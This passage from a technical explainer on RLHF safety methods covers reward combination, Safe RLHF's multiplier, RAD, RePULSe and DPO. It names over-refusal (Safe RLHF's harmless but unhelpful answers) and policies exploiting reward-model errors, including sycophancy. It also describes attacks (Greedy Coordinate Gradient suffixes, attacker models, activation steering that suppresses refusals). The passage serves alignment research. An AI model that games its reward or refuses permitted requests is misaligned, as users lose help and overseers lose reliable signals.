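| Abusive message | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mildly rude message | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Firm but civil message | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

With the sum, the abusive message scores almost the same as the bare refusal. With the product, it scores 0 and the civil message wins by a wide margin. But the product fully prevents helpfulness from offsetting harm only when the safety score is exactly 0. If the grader gave the abusive message 0.8 for safety, its product would be 0.72, which is higher than the civil message's.

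Like the plain sigmoid, the product can't fall below zero, so it does little to discourage rare failures. A policy that scores 0.9 on 99 answers and 0 on one abusive answer averages 0.891, which is still higher than a policy that scores 0.85 every time. Multiplication stops an answer's helpfulness from offsetting its own harm, but high scores on other answers can still offset it.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. Its earlier method taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 model fully answering a technical question about igniting fireworks, then refusing a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

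### Safety and helpfulness under safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of safety training on two models otherwise built alike, following the recipe for OpenAI's o4-mini. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded four responses to each.

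In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses safer on *dual-use* prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. Safety stayed about the same overall on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, though among the malicious ones it improved for hate speech, the category closest to toxicity, and fell slightly for illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

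In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point out of four on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds, because a policy can gain a point by adding general safety advice to its refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a concrete safe alternative scores 3. The grader also scored helpfulness only for responses it considered safe.

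Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, gave similar verdicts on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%. The share of responses with the worst safety rating was a third lower with safe completion, which is the most relevant result for the tail.

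The remaining failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. But none of these results isolates the effect of multiplying the scores, because o3 and GPT-5 Thinking are two different production models, and the controlled pair differed in both the fine-tuning examples and the reward.

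### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the harm cost of every possible response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee that for every response, so they limited the average instead. With the KL penalty included, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d,$$

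where $c$ is the harm cost and $d$ is the limit.

A limit needs a cost with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't supply. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model on two kinds of label. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses and also marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model should give safe responses a negative cost and unsafe ones a positive cost. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

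Separate labels also made the task clearer for the crowdworkers. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when a single label covered both.

To enforce the limit, Safe RLHF uses a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge 0$, a weight on harm that changes during training. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big),$$

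while a separate update raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\eta\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which a moving average of the cost exceeds the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta=0.1$ and a cost 2 points over the limit, $\lambda$ goes from 1 to 1.22 and then to 1.56. If the cost then drops to 1 point under the limit, $\lambda$ falls to 1.33. Training also divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier changes the balance between the scores without making the updates enormous.

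At any moment, the policy is therefore maximising a weighted sum, $r-\lambda c$. An answer with helpfulness 5 and harm cost 3 scores higher than a harmless one with helpfulness 1 as long as $\lambda$ is below 4/3. Safe RLHF still lets helpfulness offset harm, but it searches for the $\lambda$ at which the average cost meets the limit.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, collecting new data each time. From the second round, researchers also searched by hand for prompts that drew harmful responses from the model. On an evaluation set with many such prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. The new prompts probably account for part of the improvement.

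A more direct test compared Safe RLHF's multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer to Safe RLHF's results, but GPT-4 still judged their responses worse. In the idealised problem, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same optimum, so the advantage probably came from finding a weight that the seven trials missed or from changing the weight during training.

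### How harmless answers pay for harmful ones

Because harmless answers have negative costs, they earn credit against an average limit. Suppose the limit is zero and a policy gives 90 answers with a cost of −3 and ten abusive answers with a cost of +20. The average is

$$\frac{90\times(-3)+10\times 20}{100}=-0.7,$$

so the policy meets the limit with room to spare. The abusive answers could get worse, up to a cost of 27 each, before they broke it. If training then made the 90 harmless answers slightly more cautious, at −4 each, the abusive ones could go up to 36. Extra caution on questions where nobody was at risk would have paid for more abuse elsewhere.

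Developers could remove the credit by counting every negative cost as zero. The average in the example would then be 2, which exceeds the limit. Under a positive limit, though, the offsetting described earlier would remain.

The mix of prompts matters for the same reason. A policy with an average cost of +2 on hostile prompts and −3 on ordinary ones meets an average limit of zero if the training set contains equal numbers of each, but exceeds it if three-quarters of the prompts are hostile. A policy that meets the limit in training may therefore exceed it if users send a different mix.

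Training estimates the average harm score from samples, which adds another uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Its own method includes a screening step that uses held-out data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average harm score. This guards against an estimate that is too low by chance, but harmless answers can still offset harmful ones because the bound is on an average.

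### Comparing whole distributions of harm

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues compare the policy's whole distribution of harm costs with that of the reference model. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on *first-order stochastic dominance*. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the policy's responses do not exceed, so that $Q_\pi(0.9)$ is its 90th percentile. The policy's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's if

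$$Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Equivalently, the policy is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. Harmless answers can't offset harmful ones under this condition, because it must hold at each percentile separately.

Few pairs of policies satisfy such a strict condition, so RAD trains on a looser one. It adds up the improvements over the reference model and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

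$$L_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The subscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights $w(q)$ determine which percentiles count most. A multiplier enforces the target, much as in Safe RLHF.

This looser condition lacks much of dominance's appeal. Suppose the reference model and two policies each give five answers, with the costs below.

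| Model | Costs, lowest to highest | Average | $L_w$, equal weights | $L_w$, worst fifth only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | −4, −2, 0, 3, 8 | 1 | – | – |
| Policy C | −5, −3, −1, 1, 6 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Policy D | −8, −7, −6, −4, 10 | −3 | 4.4 | 0 |

Policy C improves on the reference model at every rank, so it satisfies the dominance condition. Policy D does not, because its worst answer is more harmful than the reference model's. Yet with equal weights and a target of 4, C fails and D passes, since the formula counts D's four improvements but not its deterioration.

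With equal weights, RAD's target is easier to meet than a matching limit on average cost, because RAD counts only the improvements, while the fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. The positive part is also flat wherever the policy is worse than the reference model, so there is almost no pressure to reverse a deterioration there. Chittepu and colleagues say that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges, but their main results report improvements minus deteriorations, which can't confirm that dominance holds.

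The weights do more to protect the tail. If only the worst fifth counts, C scores 2 and D scores 0, which is the right order. Putting all the weight on the worst fraction α gives a target based on CVaR. A gentler option is to increase the weight gradually with $q$. If no percentile gets worse, meeting the target guarantees that the average cost, weighted the same way, falls by at least $\kappa$.

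RAD samples responses, scores them for harm and estimates the percentiles. It then uses optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another by moving probability as little as possible, to turn the comparison into a smooth quantity with a usable gradient. In the resulting policy gradient, a response receives a bonus for each percentile that it falls at or below, so the most harmful responses receive almost none.

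### What RAD achieved

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They used $\kappa=10$ for RAD and a matching limit of −10 for Safe RLHF, since the reference model's average cost was about zero. They ran each method three times with different random seeds and the same $\beta$ of 0.1.

The cost model used in training classified responses to the BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o-mini compared the safety of responses to HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe.

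| RAD weighting | Weight on the worst 10% | Judged safe by the cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 10% | 92% ± 5 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| Linear | 19% | 94% ± 3 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% |
| Power | 27% | 96% ± 1 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 27% | 96% ± 1 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |
| CVaR (α = 0.1) | 100% | 97% ± 0 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |

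With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF on either test, as the arithmetic above suggests. Versions that emphasised the tail did somewhat better. On HarmBench, the power weighting had the clearest lead, since its win and loss rates varied by only two or three points between runs. A version that concentrated on the 90th percentile alone averaged only 88% safe responses and varied widely.

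Concentrating on the tail gave the CVaR version lower costs than Safe RLHF in the worst 10%, but a higher average cost. The CVaR version's responses also scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF's in most comparisons, while the power and exponential versions roughly matched Safe RLHF.

These are modest gains from three runs of one small model. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO for Safe RLHF and a simpler one without a critic for RAD, which may explain some of the difference. A fairer test would train a plain average limit with RAD's algorithm.

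### Measuring risk at every token

RAD uses the costs of complete responses, whereas a *nested* risk measure accounts for risk at each token. It calculates the value of a partial response from the possible next tokens, giving more weight to the worse continuations, then repeats this at the following token.

This makes nested measures more cautious. Suppose a response has two steps, and each has an even chance of adding one point of harm. The total is 0 in a quarter of cases, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter, so the worst half of complete responses has an average cost of 1.5. A nested measure that takes the worst half at each step counts a point of harm both times, which gives 2. Over hundreds of tokens, this extra caution can become large.

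*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses a nested risk measure to control drift from the reference model rather than harm. The method modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. It replaces the average drift at each token, used in an earlier token-level version of DPO, with a risk measure such as CVaR that gives more weight to unusually large departures.

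They tested it on GPT-2 Large and on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Drift was usually lower than with the earlier token-level method, and the trained policies distinguished preferred from rejected responses about as well or better. On a general test of answer quality, the better of their two variants had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for DPO. The main experiments didn't measure toxicity, and low drift doesn't imply low toxicity, since a policy that stays close to a toxic reference model stays toxic.

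*Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, from the same group, does apply nested measures to harm. It extends a method from Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, that trains for helpfulness first and safety afterwards. For a fixed multiplier, the optimum of the Safe RLHF problem splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{trained for helpfulness}}\;e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

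The first factor is the policy that training for helpfulness alone would produce, up to a constant for each prompt. Developers can therefore train that policy first, then use it as the reference model when training against harm. Both stages can use a simple algorithm such as DPO.

In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the ordinary averages in this scheme with nested risk measures for both helpfulness and harm. A token that can lead to a rare but very harmful continuation then scores worse than it would on its average outcome. They report high helpfulness, strong safety and fewer rare, severe failures on single prompts and in longer conversations. The added caution could also make a policy avoid harmless openings that only occasionally lead to harmful continuations, so it is as important to test this method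 for over-refusal as for harm.

### Choosing between a steep penalty and a limit

With a fixed penalty, developers have to decide how many points of helpfulness one point of harm is worth. If they set a limit on harm instead, they decide how much is tolerable, and training sets the penalty's weight. A limit is easier to explain, and choosing it doesn't depend on the scale of the helpfulness scores.

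Suppose a prompt has two answers, one with helpfulness 5 and harm cost 3, the other with helpfulness 1 and no harm cost, and the reference model gives each half the time. With $\beta=1$, the optimal odds of the harmful answer are $e^{4-3\lambda}$. A limit of 0.3 on the average cost allows the harmful answer 10% of the time, which requires $\lambda\approx 2.07$. If a new reward model doubles all the helpfulness scores, then with the same limit $\lambda$ rises to 3.40 and the harmful answer stays at 10%. With the penalty fixed at 2.07, the policy would give the harmful answer 86% of the time.

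A limit relies more heavily on the cost model than a fixed penalty does. The zero point and units of the cost have to be meaningful, and the training prompts have to resemble those that users send. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. A policy can keep its measured cost within the limit while producing harm that the cost model misses. The same mistakes affect a fixed penalty, but it doesn't set a target that developers could wrongly believe they have met.

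The two also fail differently when the policy cannot meet the limit. This can happen if the cost model gives even polite refusals a positive cost, or if developers set the limit lower than any sensible answer can score. The multiplier then keeps growing. Under the update rule above, with $\eta=0.1$ and a cost stuck 2 points over the limit, $\lambda$ goes from 1 to more than 1,700 in seven updates. By then, training favours a slightly lower cost even if it makes answers much less useful. Even with limits that a policy can meet, Zhang and colleagues note that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers.

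With a fixed penalty, training trades off harm against helpfulness, so the model still produces some harmful outputs. The procedure doesn't show developers when they have set the penalty too low, so they have to measure the harm separately.

Developers can combine the two by charging a fixed penalty only for the excess over the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\rho\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[c]-d\big).$$

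In the two-answer example, any $\rho$ above 2.07 keeps the harmful answer at 10%, so developers don't have to find an exact value. After the helpfulness scores double, $\rho$ must be at least 3.40. If the model cannot meet the limit, the penalty stays at $\rho$ and helpfulness keeps some influence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a fixed penalty for constrained training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights, which could let developers correct a badly chosen exchange rate without retraining.

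## Finding rare toxic outputs during training

Steeper penalties, gates and limits on harm have no direct effect on a toxic answer that the model never produces in training. The model may still produce that answer in deployment, where it handles far more requests.

### How often a rare answer comes up

Suppose a policy gives a toxic answer once in 100,000 responses, and each training step uses 512 samples. The answer appears about once every 195 steps. If each appearance halves its probability, the next wait is about 390 steps and the one after that about 780. Getting the rate below one in 100 million would take ten appearances and roughly 200,000 steps.

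If each training step samples about 500 answers, an answer with a probability of one in a million has a 60% chance of never appearing in 1,000 steps. Even if it never appears, its probability can fall because training makes other answers more likely or because penalising similar answers also makes it less likely. When the answer does appear, a heavier penalty causes a larger update. A single enormous update could in principle suppress the answer, but it would disturb much else in the network, and PPO is designed partly to prevent updates of that size.

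Unlucky sampling is only part of the problem. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse training with exact gradients, as if every possible output entered every update. In their simplest case, the logit of an output $y$ (the adjustable score that determines its probability) changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big).$$

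The push on an output is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average. A toxic answer with probability 1 in 100,000 that scores 10 points below average gets a push of −0.0001. A slightly dull answer that makes up 10% of responses and scores 0.1 below average gets −0.01, a hundred times as much. Shang and colleagues call reward errors on improbable outputs benign because they barely affect the course of training. That is reasonable when the goal is to raise average reward, but for the same reason, a *correct* low score on a rare toxic answer has little effect.

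Safety-trained models do produce rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when 10,000 responses were sampled per request, at least one was harmful for 74%. Judging errors may explain some of the rise, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. But the study's judge flagged only 18% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so errors that frequent seem unlikely.

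### Sampling bad answers from a second model

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Stephen Zhao and colleagues train a second model to produce the policy's bad answers, then lower the policy's probability of producing them. They call the method RePULSe.

It starts from a *target distribution*, which describes the samples they would like to have:

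$$q^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y)}.$$

This target resembles the optimum of ordinary reward training with the sign of the reward reversed. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the target is weighted towards low rewards. Suppose ordinary answers score 3 and a toxic answer with probability 1 in 100,000 scores −5. With $c=1$, the toxic answer makes up 2.9% of the target, or about 15 samples in 512. With $c=2$, it makes up 99%. The formula includes the policy's probability so that training concentrates on bad answers the policy might give. The target therefore changes as the policy changes. A target based on the frozen reference model did worse in limited tests.

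Sampling directly from $q^*$ is infeasible because it would require scoring every possible response, so Zhao and colleagues train a second language model $q$ to imitate $q^*$. This model can start as a copy of the policy. Their training method adapts one that Zhao et al. used in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* to draw undesirable outputs from a pretrained model.

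The imitation is imperfect, so RePULSe corrects it by *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. Each sample counts in proportion to how much likelier it is under the target than under the model that produced it. For samples $y_1,\dots,y_K$ from $q$, the weights are

$$w_i=\frac{\tilde w_i}{\sum_j\tilde w_j},\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y_i)}}{q(y_i\mid x)}.$$

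Suppose two insults have the same reward and $q$ produces them equally often. If the policy is four times as likely to produce the first, the first gets four times the weight. A good answer from $q$ gets almost no weight, provided the samples include a worse one. The main experiments used only four or five samples per prompt, so these weights are rough.

The last step adds a *suppression loss* to the ordinary reward loss. The policy's weights move in the direction

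$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the policy gradient described earlier, computed from the policy's own samples. The second makes each weighted sample from $q$ less likely, the reverse of supervised fine-tuning. The best values of $\mu$ were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values lowered the average return (reward minus the KL penalty) too much, and lower ones removed fewer bad outputs.

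Zhao and colleagues first tried a more familiar second term, which compared each bad sample's reward with the average reward of the bad samples. It failed badly because any answer better than that low average counted as a success, so the policy learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst.

Some algebra shows why suppression doesn't fade as bad answers become rare. The second term is the gradient of a logarithm, so the whole update increases

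$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mu\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{-c\,r(x,y)}\big].$$

As long as toxic answers dominate the second expectation, cutting their probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million gains about as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%. Under an ordinary penalty, the cut from 10% to 1% would gain 10,000 times as much as the other. The logarithm's drawback is that the target always adds up to one, so a prompt with no toxic answers gets as much suppression as any other, and that suppression falls on the worst of its harmless answers.

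### Why the second model has to cover many kinds of bad answer

The suppression loss does not penalise any kind of toxic answer that $q$ fails to produce. Suppose half of the target consists of slurs and half of threats, and $q$ produces only slurs. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$ averages over $q$'s own samples, which are all likely under the target, so it is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q)$, averages over the target's samples and is infinite, because $q$ gives threats zero probability.

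Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would minimise the first divergence. That may be fine for a policy, which needs only some good answer to each prompt. RePULSe instead trains $q$ to minimise the second divergence. At each token, it compares the continuations likely under the target with those already likely under $q$, and adjusts $q$ by the difference.

A simpler method raises the probability of whatever samples get weight. If all of $q$'s samples for a prompt are identical, it makes that answer more likely next time, which Zhao and colleagues saw happen. With the comparison, the two parts cancel when all the samples are the same, so $q$ doesn't change.

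### A test with exact probabilities

Measuring how often a model produces a very rare output normally takes an enormous number of samples. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in a toy experiment by limiting outputs to at most two tokens. They trained DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, on the single prompt "This man is a", using a toxicity classifier for the reward. For evaluation, they calculated the exact probability that an output contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. This took one pass through the model to get the probabilities of the first token, then one pass for each of the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens to get those of the second.

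PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method without a critic, reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe it kept falling and ended much lower, while average reward was nearly the same for every method. The result is more convincing because the word list was separate from the classifier.

However, this experiment had no KL penalty, and the trained policy wrote phrases like "member member" and "contributor contributor". The average reward didn't reflect this loss of quality. With a large KL penalty, the outputs became phrases like "world leader" and "college professor". At a similar return, RePULSe still produced fewer listed words than REINFORCE with a transformed reward.

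### Tests on chat models

The main experiments used two small chat models and 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient β | 0.2 | 2 |
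| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| A bad output scores | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test samples per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

Each RePULSe step needs samples from both models, so it takes about twice as long as an ordinary step. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy.

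Besides plain PPO and REINFORCE, the RePULSe experiments included two simpler baselines. One trains on a transformed reward, $r-k\,e^{-c\,r}$, which lowers bad scores steeply. The other keeps RePULSe's target, weights and suppression loss but samples from the policy itself instead of from the second model, so comparing it with RePULSe shows how much that model contributes. Both baselines still depend on the policy to produce the bad answers.

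RePULSe gave the best combinations of average return and bad-output rate in the larger setting. In the smaller setting, it beat the other methods only where bad outputs were already rare, which is where a second sampler should help most. The results were similar for CVaR, computed on the worst 0.01% of samples in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3% in the larger. RePULSe's lead grew when every method got the same number of updates.

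The 95% confidence intervals come from resampling the results 5,000 times, which is sensible for rates close to zero, where the usual bell-curve intervals are unreliable. But the worst 0.01% of 50,000 samples is five answers, and these tests can't detect failures at one in a million, the rate Zhao and colleagues mention when motivating the method. The tests also used the training reward model to identify bad outputs, so the results provide little evidence about harm that the model doesn't detect.

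In the examples given, the trained policies mostly declined harmful requests and still explained how to use a plunger. Over-refusal was not measured separately.

To test adversarial robustness, Zhao and colleagues used an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a string of tokens to a prompt and keeps swapping them to make a chosen harmful reply more likely. They attacked ten prompts, drew 1,000 responses to each, and counted an attack as successful if any response scored below the cutoff. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though in the larger setting mainly at higher values of $\mu$. The confidence intervals reflect differences between training runs, and because there were only ten prompts, chosen by hand, other prompts could give different results.

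One result from the preliminary tests suggests a remedy that takes much less compute. The tests included a baseline that subtracts a fixed penalty from rewards below a cutoff. Setting the cutoff at −3 reduced the outputs scoring below −5 more than setting it at −5 did. Mildly bad answers are common enough to sample, and what the policy learns from them seems to carry over to worse ones.

RePULSe's advantage probably depends on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, where policies take longer to converge, RePULSe did far worse than baselines that had made twice as many updates. Scale may also be a problem, because $q$ has little to learn from if the starting model almost never gives bad answers. To estimate failure rates after training, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe sampler by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. A sampler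 like that might give $q$ a better start. With either method, developers would have to keep a deliberately harmful model secure.

### Why fewer bad outputs must cost some return

Zhao and colleagues argue informally that with a KL penalty, a trade-off between return and the probability of bad outputs is unavoidable near the optimum. A single policy $\pi^*$ achieves the highest return, and it gives bad outputs some probability if the reference model does. Any policy with a lower probability of bad outputs must therefore have a lower return. Far from the optimum, training can still improve both at once.

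The argument doesn't say how large the cost is, but the earlier formula for the objective does. A policy's return falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The cheapest way to remove bad outputs with total probability $p$ is to delete them and scale up everything else in proportion, which costs

$$-\beta\log(1-p)\approx\beta p.$$

When bad outputs are rare, the unavoidable loss of return is tiny. With $\beta=2$ and one bad output in 1,000, it is 0.002 points, on a scale where rewards run from about −10 to 10. A larger loss comes from incomplete training or because a real network can't delete particular answers without affecting others, and better methods could reduce it.

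### Searching for prompts instead of answers

Developers more commonly look for *prompts* that make bad answers frequent. If a model gives a toxic answer once in 100,000 samples on a plain request but once in five on a disguised version, 512 samples on the disguised version will contain about 100 toxic answers. That gives an ordinary penalty many examples to penalise. Developers hope the policy also becomes safer on prompts outside the collection.

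*CHASE* (2026) trains on about 800 harmful prompts that the starting model already refuses and about 800 rewritten ones that it answered. The reward is zero for complying and higher for a refusal, with a bonus for quality. Most of the safety training comes from the rewritten prompts, because every sampled answer to the others is a refusal and the reward only separates better refusals from worse ones. The training set has no harmless prompts, so nothing in the reward discourages the model from refusing them. To preserve helpfulness, *CHASE* relies on freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, which seems a weak safeguard.

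*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as training an attacking model to write adversarial prompts, training the defending model on them, and repeating. Paulus and colleagues instead train both models at the same time. The attacker rewrites a request while keeping its meaning, and a judge compares the defender's answers. The attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or evades a harmless one, so the defender also gets practice in answering harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the success rate of attacks while preserving or improving the model's usefulness.

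Attackers can also come to rely on a few kinds of attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that a similar scheme produced defenders with competitive safety and usefulness, but the attacks tended to become much less varied, which may leave the defender exposed to unfamiliar ones. RePULSe's second model could likewise settle on a narrow range of answers. The two approaches can work together, because the policy may rarely sample some harmful answers even when given a good adversarial prompt.

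### Rare answers that the reward model misjudges

Finding a toxic answer helps only if the reward model gives it a low score. If the score is high, RePULSe's target distribution assigns the answer little probability, and the ordinary reward loss makes the model more likely to produce it.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explains why such errors go undetected. Suppose 100 equally likely kinds of bad output together make up one response in 1,000. The reward model correctly scores good outputs 0, but it scores bad ones +1 instead of −1. Its mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.004, so it looks accurate. But at $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy for that reward gives a bad output 96% of the time.

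Human labels could correct the scores, but ordinary samples seldom include the outputs that need correcting. In this example, a theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that even with 70,000 labelled samples, the retrained policy would very probably still give bad outputs at least 72% of the time. They propose labelling samples from a different distribution, which favours outputs that could become likely under some plausible correction of the reward. About 1,500 labels would then be enough. The example exaggerates the gap because it assumes that each label corrects only one output, whereas a real reward model would generalise. But in their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the policy also still exploited the reward model's errors after ordinary samples were labelled, and labelling the proposed samples reduced the problem.

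## Giving extra weight to bad answers in preference data

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, in which a toxic rejected answer gets the same label as a slightly dull one. Several methods from 2024 try to account for this difference by using the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, weighting good and bad examples separately, or adding a penalty that applies only to the bad answer.

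### Reward training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the exact solution given earlier. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so only the first affects comparisons between answers. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the current policy $\pi_\theta$ in the first term gives the policy's *implicit reward*, $\hat r(x,y)$. It is positive for answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does.

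DPO fits people's choices in the same way as a reward model does, but it uses the difference between two implicit rewards and so trains the policy itself:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\,[\log\sigma(m)],\qquad m=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $m$ is the margin between them. Training needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to these existing answers, so it doesn't require sampling or scoring new ones.

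Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, both with weight $\sigma(-m)$. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. It approaches 1 if the policy ranks the pair incorrectly and 0 once the margin $m$ is large. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

The weight does not depend on how bad the rejected answer is. If many people judged every pair, the rate of disagreement would give some information about severity. The loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.4 for an answer that loses 60% of the time, and at 4.6 for one that loses 99% of the time. With only one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the rejected answer is a death threat or a clumsy sentence.

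Pairs with a very bad answer are also scarce. In *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with an open reward model. The two answers' scores differed by more than one point in only about 25% of pairs, and by more than five points in fewer than 0.5%.

### A margin that grows with the score gap

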